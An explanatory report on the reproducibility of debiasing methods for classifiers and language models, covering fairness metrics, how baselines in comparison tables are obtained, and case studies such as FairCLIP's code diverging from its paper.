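# Why published results for debiasing methods often cannot be reproduced, and what that does to comparisons between them

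## Debiasing methods, baselines and how comparison tables are made

A debiasing method, or bias mitigation method, is a procedure for reducing a machine-learning model's unequal treatment of groups of people or its use of stereotypes. Some of these methods are for classifiers, which sort people into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it". Others are for language models, which learn stereotypes from their training text and repeat them. In this report, "debiasing" refers only to social bias and group fairness, not to correcting skewed statistical estimates.

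A paper that proposes a debiasing method usually includes a table in which the new method beats several older ones. The older methods and the model before any debiasing (the untreated model) are the baselines. Researchers who run those baselines often get different numbers from the published ones. This can happen without a mistake or bad faith, because a score depends on many choices besides the method, and two papers can make those choices differently but report their scores under the same name.

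### Where a method can act

Surveys usually sort debiasing methods by the stage at which they intervene. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) divides them into methods that change the model's inputs, its training, its behaviour while it runs, or its finished outputs. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same four categories and puts prompt design in the third. A slightly different division is more useful for anyone trying to rebuild a method: training data, training objective, prompt and output.

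Some debiasing methods change the training data. In counterfactual data augmentation, researchers copy sentences with the gendered words swapped, then train the model further on the rebalanced text. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, give the example "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe", which is copied with "she" in place of "he".

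Some debiasing methods change the training objective. One version trains two models at once. The first predicts, say, whether an applicant will repay a loan. The second is trained to predict the applicant's sex from the first model's prediction, and the first is penalized whenever the second is right.

Prompt methods don't change the model's parameters. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several that put worked examples into the prompt before the case to be decided. In the simplest balanced version, half of the examples come from the disadvantaged group and half have the favourable label.

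Output methods change a model's answer after the model produces it. One such method in the same study changes decisions only for people near the cut-off, where the model's predictions are uncertain.

Many methods fit more than one of these categories. Self-Debias first prompts a language model to write something discriminatory, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt made likely. SentenceDebias works inside the model, where it estimates a "gender direction" in the numerical representations of sentences and subtracts it. Where a method acts still matters for reproduction, because the results of a method that retrains the model vary between training runs, while those of a prompt method depend on the exact wording and the model used.

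### Three kinds of score

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 50 of the women would repay it. A model approves 48 of the 60 men who would repay and 12 of the 40 who would not. It approves 40 of the 50 women who would repay and 5 of the 50 who would not.

The demographic parity difference compares approval rates and ignores who would repay. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, defines it as the highest group rate minus the lowest:

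$$\max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ is a favourable prediction and $A$ is the group. The model approves 60% of the men and 45% of the women, so the difference is 0.15. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* notes that the same idea is also called "statistical parity", "independence" and "group fairness".

Equalized odds brings the true outcome $Y$ back in. The criterion comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and a model meets it when its predictions are independent of group among people with the same true outcome:

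$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Among applicants who would repay, the model approves 48 of 60 men and 40 of 50 women, which is 80% of each group, so the gap is 0. Among those who would not repay, it approves 30% of the men and 10% of the women, a gap of 0.20. A common version of the equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, 0.20. Li and colleagues instead report their average (the "average odds difference"), which is 0.10. They also report the first gap alone (the "equal opportunity difference"), which is 0.

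The same 200 decisions can therefore have a fairness gap of 0.15, 0.20, 0.10 or zero, depending on how it is measured. The scores also don't have to change together. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would have an equalized odds difference of zero but a demographic parity difference of 0.10, because more of the men would repay.

The third kind of score, the stereotype preference score, is used for language models. Two widely used test sets for it are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. StereoSet contains alternative completions of a sentence, such as "our housekeeper is Mexican" (the stereotype) and "our housekeeper is American". CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as a claim about people who live in trailers and the same claim about people who live in mansions. The score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability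 to the stereotypical version. A model that does this for 124 of 200 pairs scores 62. The ideal score is 50, which means the model has no overall preference.

Readers can misread results tables because bias metrics have different ideal values. A fairness gap, taken as an absolute value, is ideally zero, so lower is better. But the ideal stereotype score is 50, the middle of the scale, and a debiasing method can push a model past it. Meade and colleagues report that SentenceDebias lowered the score of GPT-2, an early language model, from 62.86 to 35.24 on the religion items of CrowS-Pairs. Although the score fell by 27.62 points, its distance from 50 grew from 12.86 to 14.76, so they count the result as 1.90 points worse.

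*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. An untreated Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 65.19 on CrowS-Pairs, and with DebiasNLG it scored 9.42. DebiasNLG would easily rank first in that column if it were sorted by raw score, lowest first, but its score is much farther from 50 than the untreated model's, 40.58 points against 15.19.

A stereotype score of 50 doesn't prove success either, because a model that chooses at random also scores 50 on average. StereoSet therefore also includes a language modeling score, which measures how often the model prefers a meaningful completion to a nonsensical one, such as "our housekeeper is computer". *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports that a method called FairFil brought BERT, an older text-encoding model, to a stereotype score of 50.93, while its language modeling score fell from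 84.17 to 44.85.

### How a results table comes together

Every score in a results table depends on an evaluation protocol, which covers everything that determines how the score is produced: the data and their split into training, validation and test parts, the prompt, the decoding (the rule by which a language model picks its next word), the metric's formula, and the rule for selecting which trained version to report. The protocol effect is the change in a method's expected score when the protocol changes but the method does not, and it can be large. Li and colleagues evaluated prompt methods on realistic data and on artificially balanced test sets like those in earlier papers, with equal proportions of each group and label. Measured fairness was between 36.2% and 138.4% better on the balanced sets.

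A comparison of methods is cleanest when every row shares one protocol. Often the rows do not even share a laboratory. He and colleagues proposed MABEL, which retrains BERT on sentence pairs with swapped gender words, and they are unusually open about where each number in their tables came from. These are their stereotype scores for gender, with an ideal of 50 in both columns:

| Row | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Where the number came from |
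|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 60.28 | 57.25 | not marked as copied |
| Dropout | 60.66 | 55.34 | copied from Meade and colleagues |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 59.61 | 56.11 | copied from Meade and colleagues |
| INLP | 57.25 | 51.15 | copied from Meade and colleagues |
| Sent-Debias (SentenceDebias) | 59.37 | 52.29 | copied from Meade and colleagues |
| Auto-Debias | none | 54.92 | copied from the method's own paper |
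| Context-Debias | 59.35 | 58.01 | rerun from its authors' trained model |
| FairFil | 50.93 | 49.03 | reimplemented |
| MABEL | 56.92 | 50.76 | the new method |

The three rows closest to 50 on CrowS-Pairs are MABEL, the new method (0.76 points away); FairFil, a reimplemented baseline (0.97); and INLP, a baseline whose score was copied (1.15). MABEL's lead over FairFil is 0.21 points, less than the roughly 0.38 points that each of the test's 266 gender items is worth.

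**Copied baselines.** A copied baseline is a score that the new authors take from an earlier paper, normally the method's own, without rerunning the method. Copying is routine. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) sets aside "countless cases" of it as outside its subject. One advantage is that the score reflects the implementation and tuning of people who knew the method and wanted it to do well (or, when the number comes from a third paper, of whoever ran it there). But the new authors have no control over the protocol. If the earlier paper used a different split or formula, the gap between two rows mixes a difference between methods with a protocol effect, and readers can't separate the two using the table.

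The untreated model offers a partial check. BERT's scores of 60.28 and 57.25 match those in Meade and colleagues to the second decimal. Scoring a published model involves no new training, so two groups using the same protocol should agree that closely. The match is decent evidence that the copied rows belong in this table, but it doesn't show how well anyone trained the debiased models.

To rerun a baseline, the new authors run the original authors' released code or load their published trained model. The implementation stays fixed, and every row of the comparison table uses the same protocol. Rerunning does not control for the versions of the surrounding software, how well the old settings suit a new model or task, or whether the released code is the code that produced the published numbers.

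Another of MABEL's tables shows how much the choice between copying and rerunning can matter, because it lists Context-Debias twice. The test, Bias-NLI, pairs sentences such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel" and asks whether one follows from the other. The right answer is always "neutral". Context-Debias answered correctly on 90.6% of pairs when He and colleagues reran it, but the figure copied from its original paper was 96.8%. MABEL scored 97.7%, so its lead is 7.1 points over the rerun result and 0.9 over the copied one. The two rows also differ in protocol, since the original paper fine-tuned its model on one collection of sentence pairs and He and colleagues used another. The rerun row is the fairer comparison for that reason, but a reader who saw it alone would not know that the older method's published score was within a point of MABEL's.

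**Reimplemented baselines.** When an earlier method has no working code, researchers proposing a new one write their own version of it from the paper's description. This gives them full control of the protocol, but they have to guess whatever the description leaves out, and they have less reason to refine a rival's method than their own.

FairFil had no public code, so He and colleagues rebuilt it without one optional component. They compared their version with the published results on a test of how strongly gendered words associate with careers, science and the arts, where zero is ideal. The average scores were close, at 0.179 for the original and 0.188 for the rebuilt version, but the scores on the test's six parts differed much more. One went from 0.218 to 0.055 and another from 0.320 to 0.530. If they had published only the average, the rebuilt version would have seemed to match the original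 almost exactly.

Raj and colleagues reimplemented all eleven of their baselines. They kept each original paper's settings, prompts, training objective and decoding, and changed only the model, the file paths and the batch size that their hardware required. This rule is clear and treats the baselines alike, but it applies settings chosen for other models to new ones, where they may fit badly. DebiasNLG scored below 10 on CrowS-Pairs on all three models in the study, which could mean that the method overshoots that far on current models or that it needed retuning.

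A paper can also use both copied and rerun results for the same baseline. MABEL copies the SentenceDebias results in the table above and reruns the method for its other main comparisons.

### Words for getting a result again

Getting the same number again from the same code and data shows that the computation is repeatable, while getting it with new code or on new data is evidence that the finding does not depend on one program or one dataset. The usual words for the two, "reproduce" and "replicate", have no settled meaning. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects the competing definitions, including "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reverses this, requiring the original data and code for reproducibility and new data for replicability. The Association for Computing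 Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, has used both conventions. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions, so that "reproduced" now means that another team got the result with the authors' own materials and "replicated" means that it did so with materials developed independently.

The rebuilt FairFil is a good test of these schemes because it combined new code with existing test data. If its scores had matched the original's, the result would be "replicated" under ACM's definitions and "robust" in a grid that Belz and colleagues reprint. Neither of the National Academies' two terms covers new code run on existing data.

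Belz and colleagues speak of reproduction under the same conditions and under varied conditions, and the terms used from here on are close to theirs. Reproducing a result means obtaining the published score again, by any method. Rerunning means doing so with the original authors' code and data, and reimplementing means doing so with newly written code. A test on new data is called exactly that, and "replicate" appears only where a source uses it.

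## How often reproduction fails and what counts as failure

Belz and colleagues collected 549 attempts to reproduce a published score in natural language processing (NLP) under the same conditions. In 36 cases the second team got no score, for instance because the code did not work. Of the other 513 scores, 77 matched the original exactly, roughly half were within 1% of it, and roughly four fifths were within 5%. The failure rate among these 513 is therefore about 85% if a score has to match exactly, 50% if it has to be within 1%, and 20% if it has to be within 5%.

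### Four standards

Closeness is not the only thing a second team can look for. Cohen and colleagues, whose 2018 scheme appears in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022), distinguish between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. For debiasing methods it helps to split "finding" in two, because a method can beat the untreated model in both studies and still change places with its rivals. That gives four standards:

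- **Same number:** the new score lies within a stated tolerance of the old one.
- **Same direction:** the method moves the metric the same way, relative to the untreated model.
- **Same ranking:** the methods come out in the same order.
- **Same conclusion:** what the original authors inferred from their numbers still follows from the new ones.

Suppose a paper introduces method C and concludes that it reduces the fairness gap more than the older methods A and B. A second team runs everything again. These numbers are invented:

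| Row | Gap in the original paper | Gap found by the second team |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Method A | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Method B | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Method C (new) | 0.08 | 0.14 |

With a tolerance of 10%, none of the three methods' results reproduces the original number. The closest, method A, is off by 27%. All three effects have the same direction as in the original, but A and B have swapped places in the ranking. The conclusion that C reduces the gap most still holds.

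Whether the second team reproduced that conclusion depends on how the original paper worded it. The team also measured a reduction of 0.12, which confirms the conclusion if it was that C cuts the gap by 0.12. But that reduction is only 46% of the team's original gap, which refutes the conclusion if it was that C more than halves the gap.

A reproduction can also come close to the original number but lead to a different conclusion. If an auditor accepts any model with a gap of at most 0.05, a change from 0.049 to 0.051 turns a pass into a fail. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of fairness audits, therefore counts six kinds of non-reproducibility, including changes in whether a model passes at 0.05 and in whether the largest gap between groups is statistically significant.

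Some researchers define a successful reproduction by its conclusion, which is usually what readers care about most. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, accept a different outcome as long as the same analysis leads to the same conclusion. But people disagree about when the conclusion is the same. Belz and colleagues describe four teams that each tried to reproduce the same essay-scoring paper and found similarly large deviations, yet only one team called its attempt a failure. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) warns that agreement in such judgements is generally low, but also argues against labelling every inexact score "not reproduced", since some scores are much closer than others.

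Reporting the degree to which a result was reproduced partly solves this problem. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) uses a different measure for each kind of result: a coefficient of variation for single scores, correlations for sets of scores, and, for findings, the share of pairwise rankings that the second study confirms. In the invented table, the second study confirms five of the six pairwise rankings, which is more informative than "the ranking changed".

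### Double-Hard Debias and Badder Seeds

Double-Hard Debias is a method for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many older language systems. It removes a component related to word frequency, then one related to gender. Aekula, Garg and Gupta (2021), in *[RE] Double-Hard Debias*, reran the method with the original code. They confirmed that it leaves the embeddings useful, with scores on word analogies and word categories within 0.5% of the published values.

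The claim that it reduces bias fared less well. Aekula and colleagues got comparable results on one bias test out of three, which measures how strongly gendered names associate with topics such as science. They could not run the code for another, which checks whether a system links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. The remaining test takes the most gendered words, has an algorithm sort them into two clusters, and measures how well the clusters match gender. Lower accuracy is better, and 50% is what chance would give. Hard-GloVe, in the table below, is the closest rival:

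| Words per gender | Hard-GloVe, original | Hard-GloVe, rerun | Double-Hard, original | Double-Hard, rerun | Lead, original | Lead, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.0 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 66.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 55.5 | 74.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 68.1 | 80.2 | 59.5 | 70.4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |

The rerun scores are 11 to 19 points worse, even though Aekula and colleagues tried several random starting points for the clustering and reported the best result. Double-Hard Debias still ranks first, by a similar margin, so the two studies agree on which method to use but differ greatly on how much gender information is left. Aekula and colleagues also noticed that a chart in the original paper shows the best score for 1,000 words near 70, which is closer to their 70.4 than to the 59.5 in the original table.

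The reproduction by van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds* can fairly be called "largely successful", a description too generous for the previous attempt. They reproduced a paper whose main claim was that seed terms are unreliable. Seed terms are the word lists (such as "she, woman, girl") that researchers use to measure bias in embeddings. No code was public, so van der Togt and colleagues wrote all of it themselves and settled missing details in a long email exchange with one of the original authors.

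Some numbers in the reproduction differed greatly from the originals. It found 109,713 distinct words in the same 8,888 *New York Times* articles, compared with 162,998 in the original. But most of the findings held. Measured bias varied greatly between published word lists for the same category, and shuffling the word pairs spoiled the measurement. More similar word lists gave a less clear-cut measure in Wikipedia text, as in the original study, but this pattern almost disappeared in Goodreads book reviews.

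This study examined how bias is measured, not a debiasing method. Its claim was unusually easy to confirm because two teams can agree that bias scores are unstable without getting the same scores. To confirm that one method beats another by two points, they would need to find nearly the same difference between the methods' scores.

### Verdicts from 2025 and 2026

More recent attempts have had very different outcomes. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) tested MORAL, which reorders suggested connections in a social network. *Reproducing FACTER* (Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that repairs the prompts of a language model used to recommend films. *Measuring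 Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reran earlier measurements of gender bias in language models, then changed the prompts used in them.

| What was tested | Study | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FairCLIP | Bakker and colleagues | Weak support for the claim that CLIP is biased, none for the claim that FairCLIP improves fairness and performance |
| Gender-bias measurements | *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* | Overall patterns held, some results for specific models did not |
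| FACTER | Miró López-Feliu and colleagues | Fewer violations by the method's own moving threshold, no consistent gain on other fairness measures, different recommendation quality |
| MORAL | Oldenburg and colleagues | All three claims reproduced, after corrections to the released code |

An earlier study, *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (Nijdam, Sprott and colleagues, 2024), fully confirmed two claims about a fairness method called Graphair and partly confirmed a third. Five studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they did not apply the same standard. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, for example, required an effect in the same direction as the original and of comparable size.

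### Base rates

No survey appears to cover reproduction rates for debiasing methods as a whole. The closest one covers recommender systems, which suggest films, music or products. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) searched leading conferences and journals, found 15 papers that proposed a way to treat users more fairly, and classed 8 of them (53%) as reproducible.

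Boratto and colleagues called a method reproducible if they could obtain working code that needed only small changes to accept another dataset, a criterion that matches none of the four standards. They did not check whether the code gave the published numbers, so it is unknown how many of the 15 would pass that check. Only two of the eight papers that make up the 53% linked to complete code, and Boratto and colleagues had to contact the authors for most of the others.

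Machine learning in general has better figures. Edward Raff's 2019 study, cited in *RECLAIM* (2026), reproduced 162 of 255 papers (63.5%) without using the authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if more than 75% of its experiments supported the conclusion. Gundersen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI studies and attempted to reproduce 22, spending up to 40 hours on each. They reproduced six fully and five in part. Later papers quote this as 50%, which leaves out the eight studies they dropped because they could not get the data or hardware. If those eight count as failures, the rate is 37%.

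Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies these two rates to the whole field and estimates that the number of reproducible papers grew from about 305 in 2014 to about 7,265 in 2024. Since the rates come from 22 papers, all from 2016 or earlier, that estimate is better evidence of how many authors now share code and data than of how many results would hold. Gundersen and colleagues also cite a smaller NLP study that succeeded with only two of eight papers, although all eight had open code and data.

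Reproduction rates also look higher when researchers count claims instead of papers. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI agents reproduced 76.6% of 1,695 quantitative claims and 79.8% of 495 qualitative ones from 20 papers. At those rates, a paper with ten claims could easily have two that fail to reproduce.

On this evidence, exact numbers often fail to reproduce, and so do whole papers in machine learning generally. It is a reasonable guess that the conclusions of debiasing papers often fail too, based on neighbouring fields and a handful of cases.

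### Which papers get reproduced

Researchers do not choose debiasing papers for reproduction at random. The Badder Seeds, Graphair, FairCLIP, FACTER and MORAL reproductions all came from the University of Amsterdam. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes a compulsory master's course there in which groups of students reproduce a recent paper in a month. Nine of the 23 reports that an international reproducibility challenge accepted in 2021 came from this course.

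The instructors choose 10 to 15 papers in advance. At least one dataset must be public, the experiments must run on a single graphics processor, and three or four students must be able to rebuild the method in the time available. Teaching assistants also read the papers beforehand to check them. These rules suit a course, but they exclude papers that rely on private data or very large models, or that describe their methods too vaguely to follow. If such papers are harder to reproduce, as they probably are, the published attempts make the literature look more reproducible than it is. Several groups also work on the same paper, so the number of attempts overstates the number of methods tested.

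The nine accepted reports may not be representative of the course's projects. About 150 students a year produce some 40 to 50 projects, so the nine reports are roughly a fifth of one year's work. Lucic and colleagues do not report how the rest turned out. Failures make more interesting reports than confirmations, which could lower the published rate of successful reproduction. But students who fail to reproduce a result may also doubt their own work and not submit it, which would raise that rate.

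Many failed reproductions never appear in a reproduction study. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues reported that they could not run UP5, an older method that the FACTER paper had used as a baseline, so they printed its published scores for reference only. In an ordinary methods paper, the only sign of the same failure may be a copied score or a missing row.

### When the reproducer is at fault

Original authors can fairly object that a failed attempt may only show that the second team made a mistake or gave up too early. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen, 2026) reports that 14 of the 22 attempts in the study by Gundersen and colleagues hit the 40-hour limit. The same objection applies to the pronoun test for Double-Hard Debias, since Aekula and colleagues never got a result that could contradict the original, and they had no contact with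 its authors.

*RECLAIM* offers more direct evidence because it gives different AI agents the same task. Even when researchers had verified that the code, data and trained models were all available, the best agent reproduced only 41% of papers. On papers whose models needed retraining, the best agent got at least a partial result in 67% of runs and the weakest in 27%. That gap comes from differences between the agents rather than the papers.

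Reproduction also seems to succeed more often when the original authors help. *Position* (2026), an essay on making research easier to verify, puts the reproduction rate at 85% with their help. Some of that increase may be due to selection, since authors who answer questions may also be the ones who kept their work in order.

Some reruns do come close to the published results. In *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), students retrained published systems with the original settings and data. On average they came close to the published accuracy, and their level of experience made no significant difference. In Aekula and colleagues' rerun of Double-Hard Debias, another debiased embedding scored 89.4 on the 1,000-word clustering test, against a published 88.5. If they had set up the whole test wrongly, that score should have been off as well.

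Belz and colleagues examined 436 reproduced scores that differed from the originals, and 59.2% of them were worse. This does not show why the scores differed. Mistakes by the second teams would produce that pattern, since a bug rarely improves a score, but so would original authors publishing their luckiest run.

Gundersen and colleagues chose not to contact anyone because they thought a paper's documentation should contain everything necessary. In 39 reproduction studies that Snelleman and colleagues examined, contacting the authors for further information was unsuccessful in 36.84% of cases. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues corresponded with FACTER's authors, but still call their study a best-effort audit and not a definitive judgement.

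When researchers run a baseline badly, its low score makes their own method look better in a comparison table. This happens whether they were careless or the older paper left out details they needed, so who is to blame matters less for the comparison than for anyone's reputation.

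## Missing code and code that differs from the paper

A team that cannot reproduce a published score may have made a mistake, or it may have lacked something the original team had. The table lists what can be missing and what the second team then has to guess.

| Not released | What a second team has to guess |
|---|---|
| The method's code | Every step that the paper describes loosely or skips |
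| Trained weights (the numbers a model has learned) | How to train the model again: settings, training seed, when to stop |
| Split files | Which examples belong in the training, validation and test parts |
| Metric code | Which version of the formula the authors used, and how they scaled it |
| Baseline settings | How long and how strongly to apply each older method |

Missing weights can rule out a baseline, as they did for UP5 in the FACTER reproduction. The other gaps are easier to fill, but each requires a guess that can change the score. Oldenburg and colleagues encountered three of these gaps in their reproduction of MORAL, although MORAL's authors had released a repository and reported that it reproduced their results out of the box.

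The MORAL paper divides each network's links into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. But a model that predicts links also has to be tested on pairs of people who are not connected, and the paper does not explain how to choose them. The choice affects MORAL's accuracy measure, precision, which is the share of the 1,000 top-ranked pairs that are real links. A random ranking has a precision of about 50% if half of the candidate pairs are real links, but only about 10% if a tenth are. Oldenburg and colleagues wrote their own procedure, which samples unconnected pairs with the same mix of groups as the connected ones.

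**The metric.** MORAL's fairness metric, NDKL, sorts pairs into types (two women, two men, or one of each) and compares the mix of types near the top of the ranking with the mix in the whole network:

$$\text{NDKL@}K = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{\pi}_k \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the target mix, $\hat{\pi}_k$ is the mix among the first $k$ pairs, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights $1/\log_2(k+1)$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The repository had no code for NDKL, so the published fairness scores must have come from code outside it.

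MORAL's NDKL code, which was sent on request, did not match the paper's formula either. It contained an extra normalization and computed the divergence differently. Even swapping the two distributions changes the result. If the target is 50% and 50% and the ranking has 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 in one order and 0.51 in the other. Oldenburg and colleagues reimplemented the metric from the formula.

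The MORAL paper did not fully specify the settings of its baselines, so the second team took them from the baselines' own papers where it could. One baseline, DetConstSort, has no official code, so the team adapted a version that a different research group had written for another study.

### Code that runs but computes something else

Released code can also run without errors but compute something other than what the paper describes. This is harder to notice than a missing file, and it is not rare. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts 238 contradictions between papers and code in a sample of recent machine-learning research.

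*FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a way to make the image-text model CLIP fairer in medicine, is a good example because its code was easy to get. Its public repository dates from April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The main test is diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease, from 10,000 eye scans with clinical notes. The fine-tuned model compares each scan with the phrases "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma" and picks the closer one.

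FairCLIP changes the training objective by adding a penalty, called a regularizer, to CLIP's usual loss. As the paper describes it, the penalty works like this:

1. Take a batch of scans with their notes. CLIP turns each scan and each note into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. Multiply each scan's vector by the vector of its own note (the inner product). The result is a similarity score for that pair. If the scans' vectors are the rows of a matrix $I$ and the notes' vectors are the rows of $T$, these scores are the diagonal of $IT^\top$.
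3. Compare the distribution of scores in the whole batch with the distribution in one group, such as Black patients. The measure is the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
4. Add up the distances for all groups, multiply the sum by a setting $\lambda$, and add the result to the loss.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FairCLIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda \sum_{a} d(\mathcal{D}_{\text{batch}}, \mathcal{D}_{a})$$

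If CLIP matches scans with notes equally well in every group, the distributions are the same and the penalty is close to zero.

Bakker and colleagues found that the released code departs from this description in two places. First, it takes the diagonal of a different matrix, $IT^\top TI^\top$. Multiplying this out shows what the change does. The entry for scan $i$ is

$$\sum_j (I_i \cdot T_j)^2,$$

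the sum of the squared similarities between that scan and every note in the batch, including other patients' notes. Take a batch of two patients. A scan with a similarity of 0.9 to its own note and 0.1 to the other patient's gets 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A scan with 0.1 for its own note and 0.9 for the wrong one also gets 0.82. The paper's score separates these two cases and the code's score does not.

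Second, the code divides each group's scores by their sum before it computes the distance, which removes the overall level of the scores. If 32 patients in one group all score 0.4 and 32 in another all score 0.8, every score becomes 1/32, although a fairness penalty should detect this difference in level.

### Choosing a model on the test data

The third problem Bakker and colleagues found was in the evaluation, where FairCLIP's code appeared to use the test data to choose the best model. Training produces many candidate models, because researchers try several settings and can save a version after each pass through the data. Researchers are supposed to choose among the candidates using the validation data and use the test data only for the final score.

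Reporting the highest of several test scores inflates the result, because every test score is partly luck and the highest is usually a lucky one. If ten candidates are equally good and their test scores vary independently around the true value with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

A comparison table does not necessarily cancel this error out. The expected excess is about 0.8 points with three tries and about 2.0 with 30, so a new method that gets 30 tries would be expected to lead a baseline that gets three by about 1.2 points without being any better. Debiasing methods tend to need more tries than plain training because they have at least one more setting to tune, the strength of the debiasing ($\lambda$ in FairCLIP).

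It isn't known how much selecting on the test data added to FairCLIP's published scores. Bakker and colleagues selected on the validation data in all their experiments, so none of their runs isolate its effect. They suggest that selecting on the test data may help explain why the published settings beat the ones from their own search. But the published settings also did better on the validation data, where a choice made on the test data has no built-in advantage.

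### What happened to FairCLIP's results

Bakker and colleagues trained FairCLIP in two ways. One used the official code with the published settings, changing only the data used for model selection. The other, A-FairCLIP, used code they had changed to match the paper's formula and settings from their own search. They ran each version three times, separately for race, gender, ethnicity and language.

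The work on the glaucoma data took about 979 GPU hours, including 864 spent searching for settings. Training all the FairCLIP models with the official code took about eight. Finding settings for a corrected version of a method can therefore take a hundred times as much GPU time as rerunning the method with known settings.

The main baseline is plain fine-tuning, which trains CLIP on the same data without the penalty. The table gives the AUC, the probability (in percent) that the model ranks a random patient with glaucoma above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 50. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

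| Model | Original paper | Official code, rerun | Aligned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.84 ± 0.90 | 70.14 ± 1.63 | none |
| FairCLIP, race | 70.24 ± 1.26 | 66.34 ± 1.60 | 59.54 ± 4.79 |
| FairCLIP, gender | 69.76 ± 2.49 | 65.69 ± 1.98 | 70.00 ± 1.94 |
| FairCLIP, ethnicity | 69.30 ± 1.87 | 65.33 ± 4.15 | 62.21 ± 9.53 |
| FairCLIP, language | 70.08 ± 1.14 | 64.23 ± 1.60 | 71.04 ± 1.99 |

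In the original paper, all four FairCLIP models scored higher than plain fine-tuning, by 1.5 to 2.4 points. In the rerun, all four scored lower, by 3.8 to 5.9 points. For the model trained on race, a lead of 2.40 points became a deficit of 3.80 because FairCLIP's score fell by 3.90 and the fine-tuning baseline's rose by 2.30. More than a third of that reversal therefore came from the baseline, and an error in implementing the fairness penalty can't explain that part because the baseline doesn't use one.

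The fairness results were less uniform. In the original paper, FairCLIP cut the demographic parity gap between racial groups from 15.35 to 6.07 percentage points. In the rerun, the gap was 8.75 with plain fine-tuning and 11.77 with FairCLIP. The gender gap also shrank in the original and grew in the rerun. For ethnicity and language, FairCLIP had smaller gaps in the rerun. But the largest group makes up more than 95% of the data for each attribute, and the standard deviations are about as large as the differences or larger.

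Correcting the formula did not make the method consistently better than plain fine-tuning. The corrected version roughly matched plain fine-tuning on gender, the attribute the team had tuned it on, and did slightly better on language. It did much worse on race and ethnicity, where the results also varied a lot between runs.

The penalty did reduce the Sinkhorn distance. With the official code, the distance for Black patients was about 12,182 after plain fine-tuning and about 31 after FairCLIP training on race. For Asian patients, it fell from about 4,782 to 29. But the diagnoses did not become fairer. The model trained on language rather than race had the smallest demographic parity gap between racial groups. This suggests that the problem lies partly in the assumption that similar score distributions lead to fair diagnoses, and not only in the code.

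The published value of $\lambda$ is also a problem for anyone who reimplements FairCLIP from the paper. It is 0.0000001, while the search with the aligned code selected 0.07, which is 700,000 times larger. The two versions of the penalty are on very different scales, so a $\lambda$ chosen for one does not suit the other. A researcher who wrote the correct formula and copied the published $\lambda$ would probably get a penalty too weak to matter, and might then report a FairCLIP baseline that performs just like plain fine-tuning.

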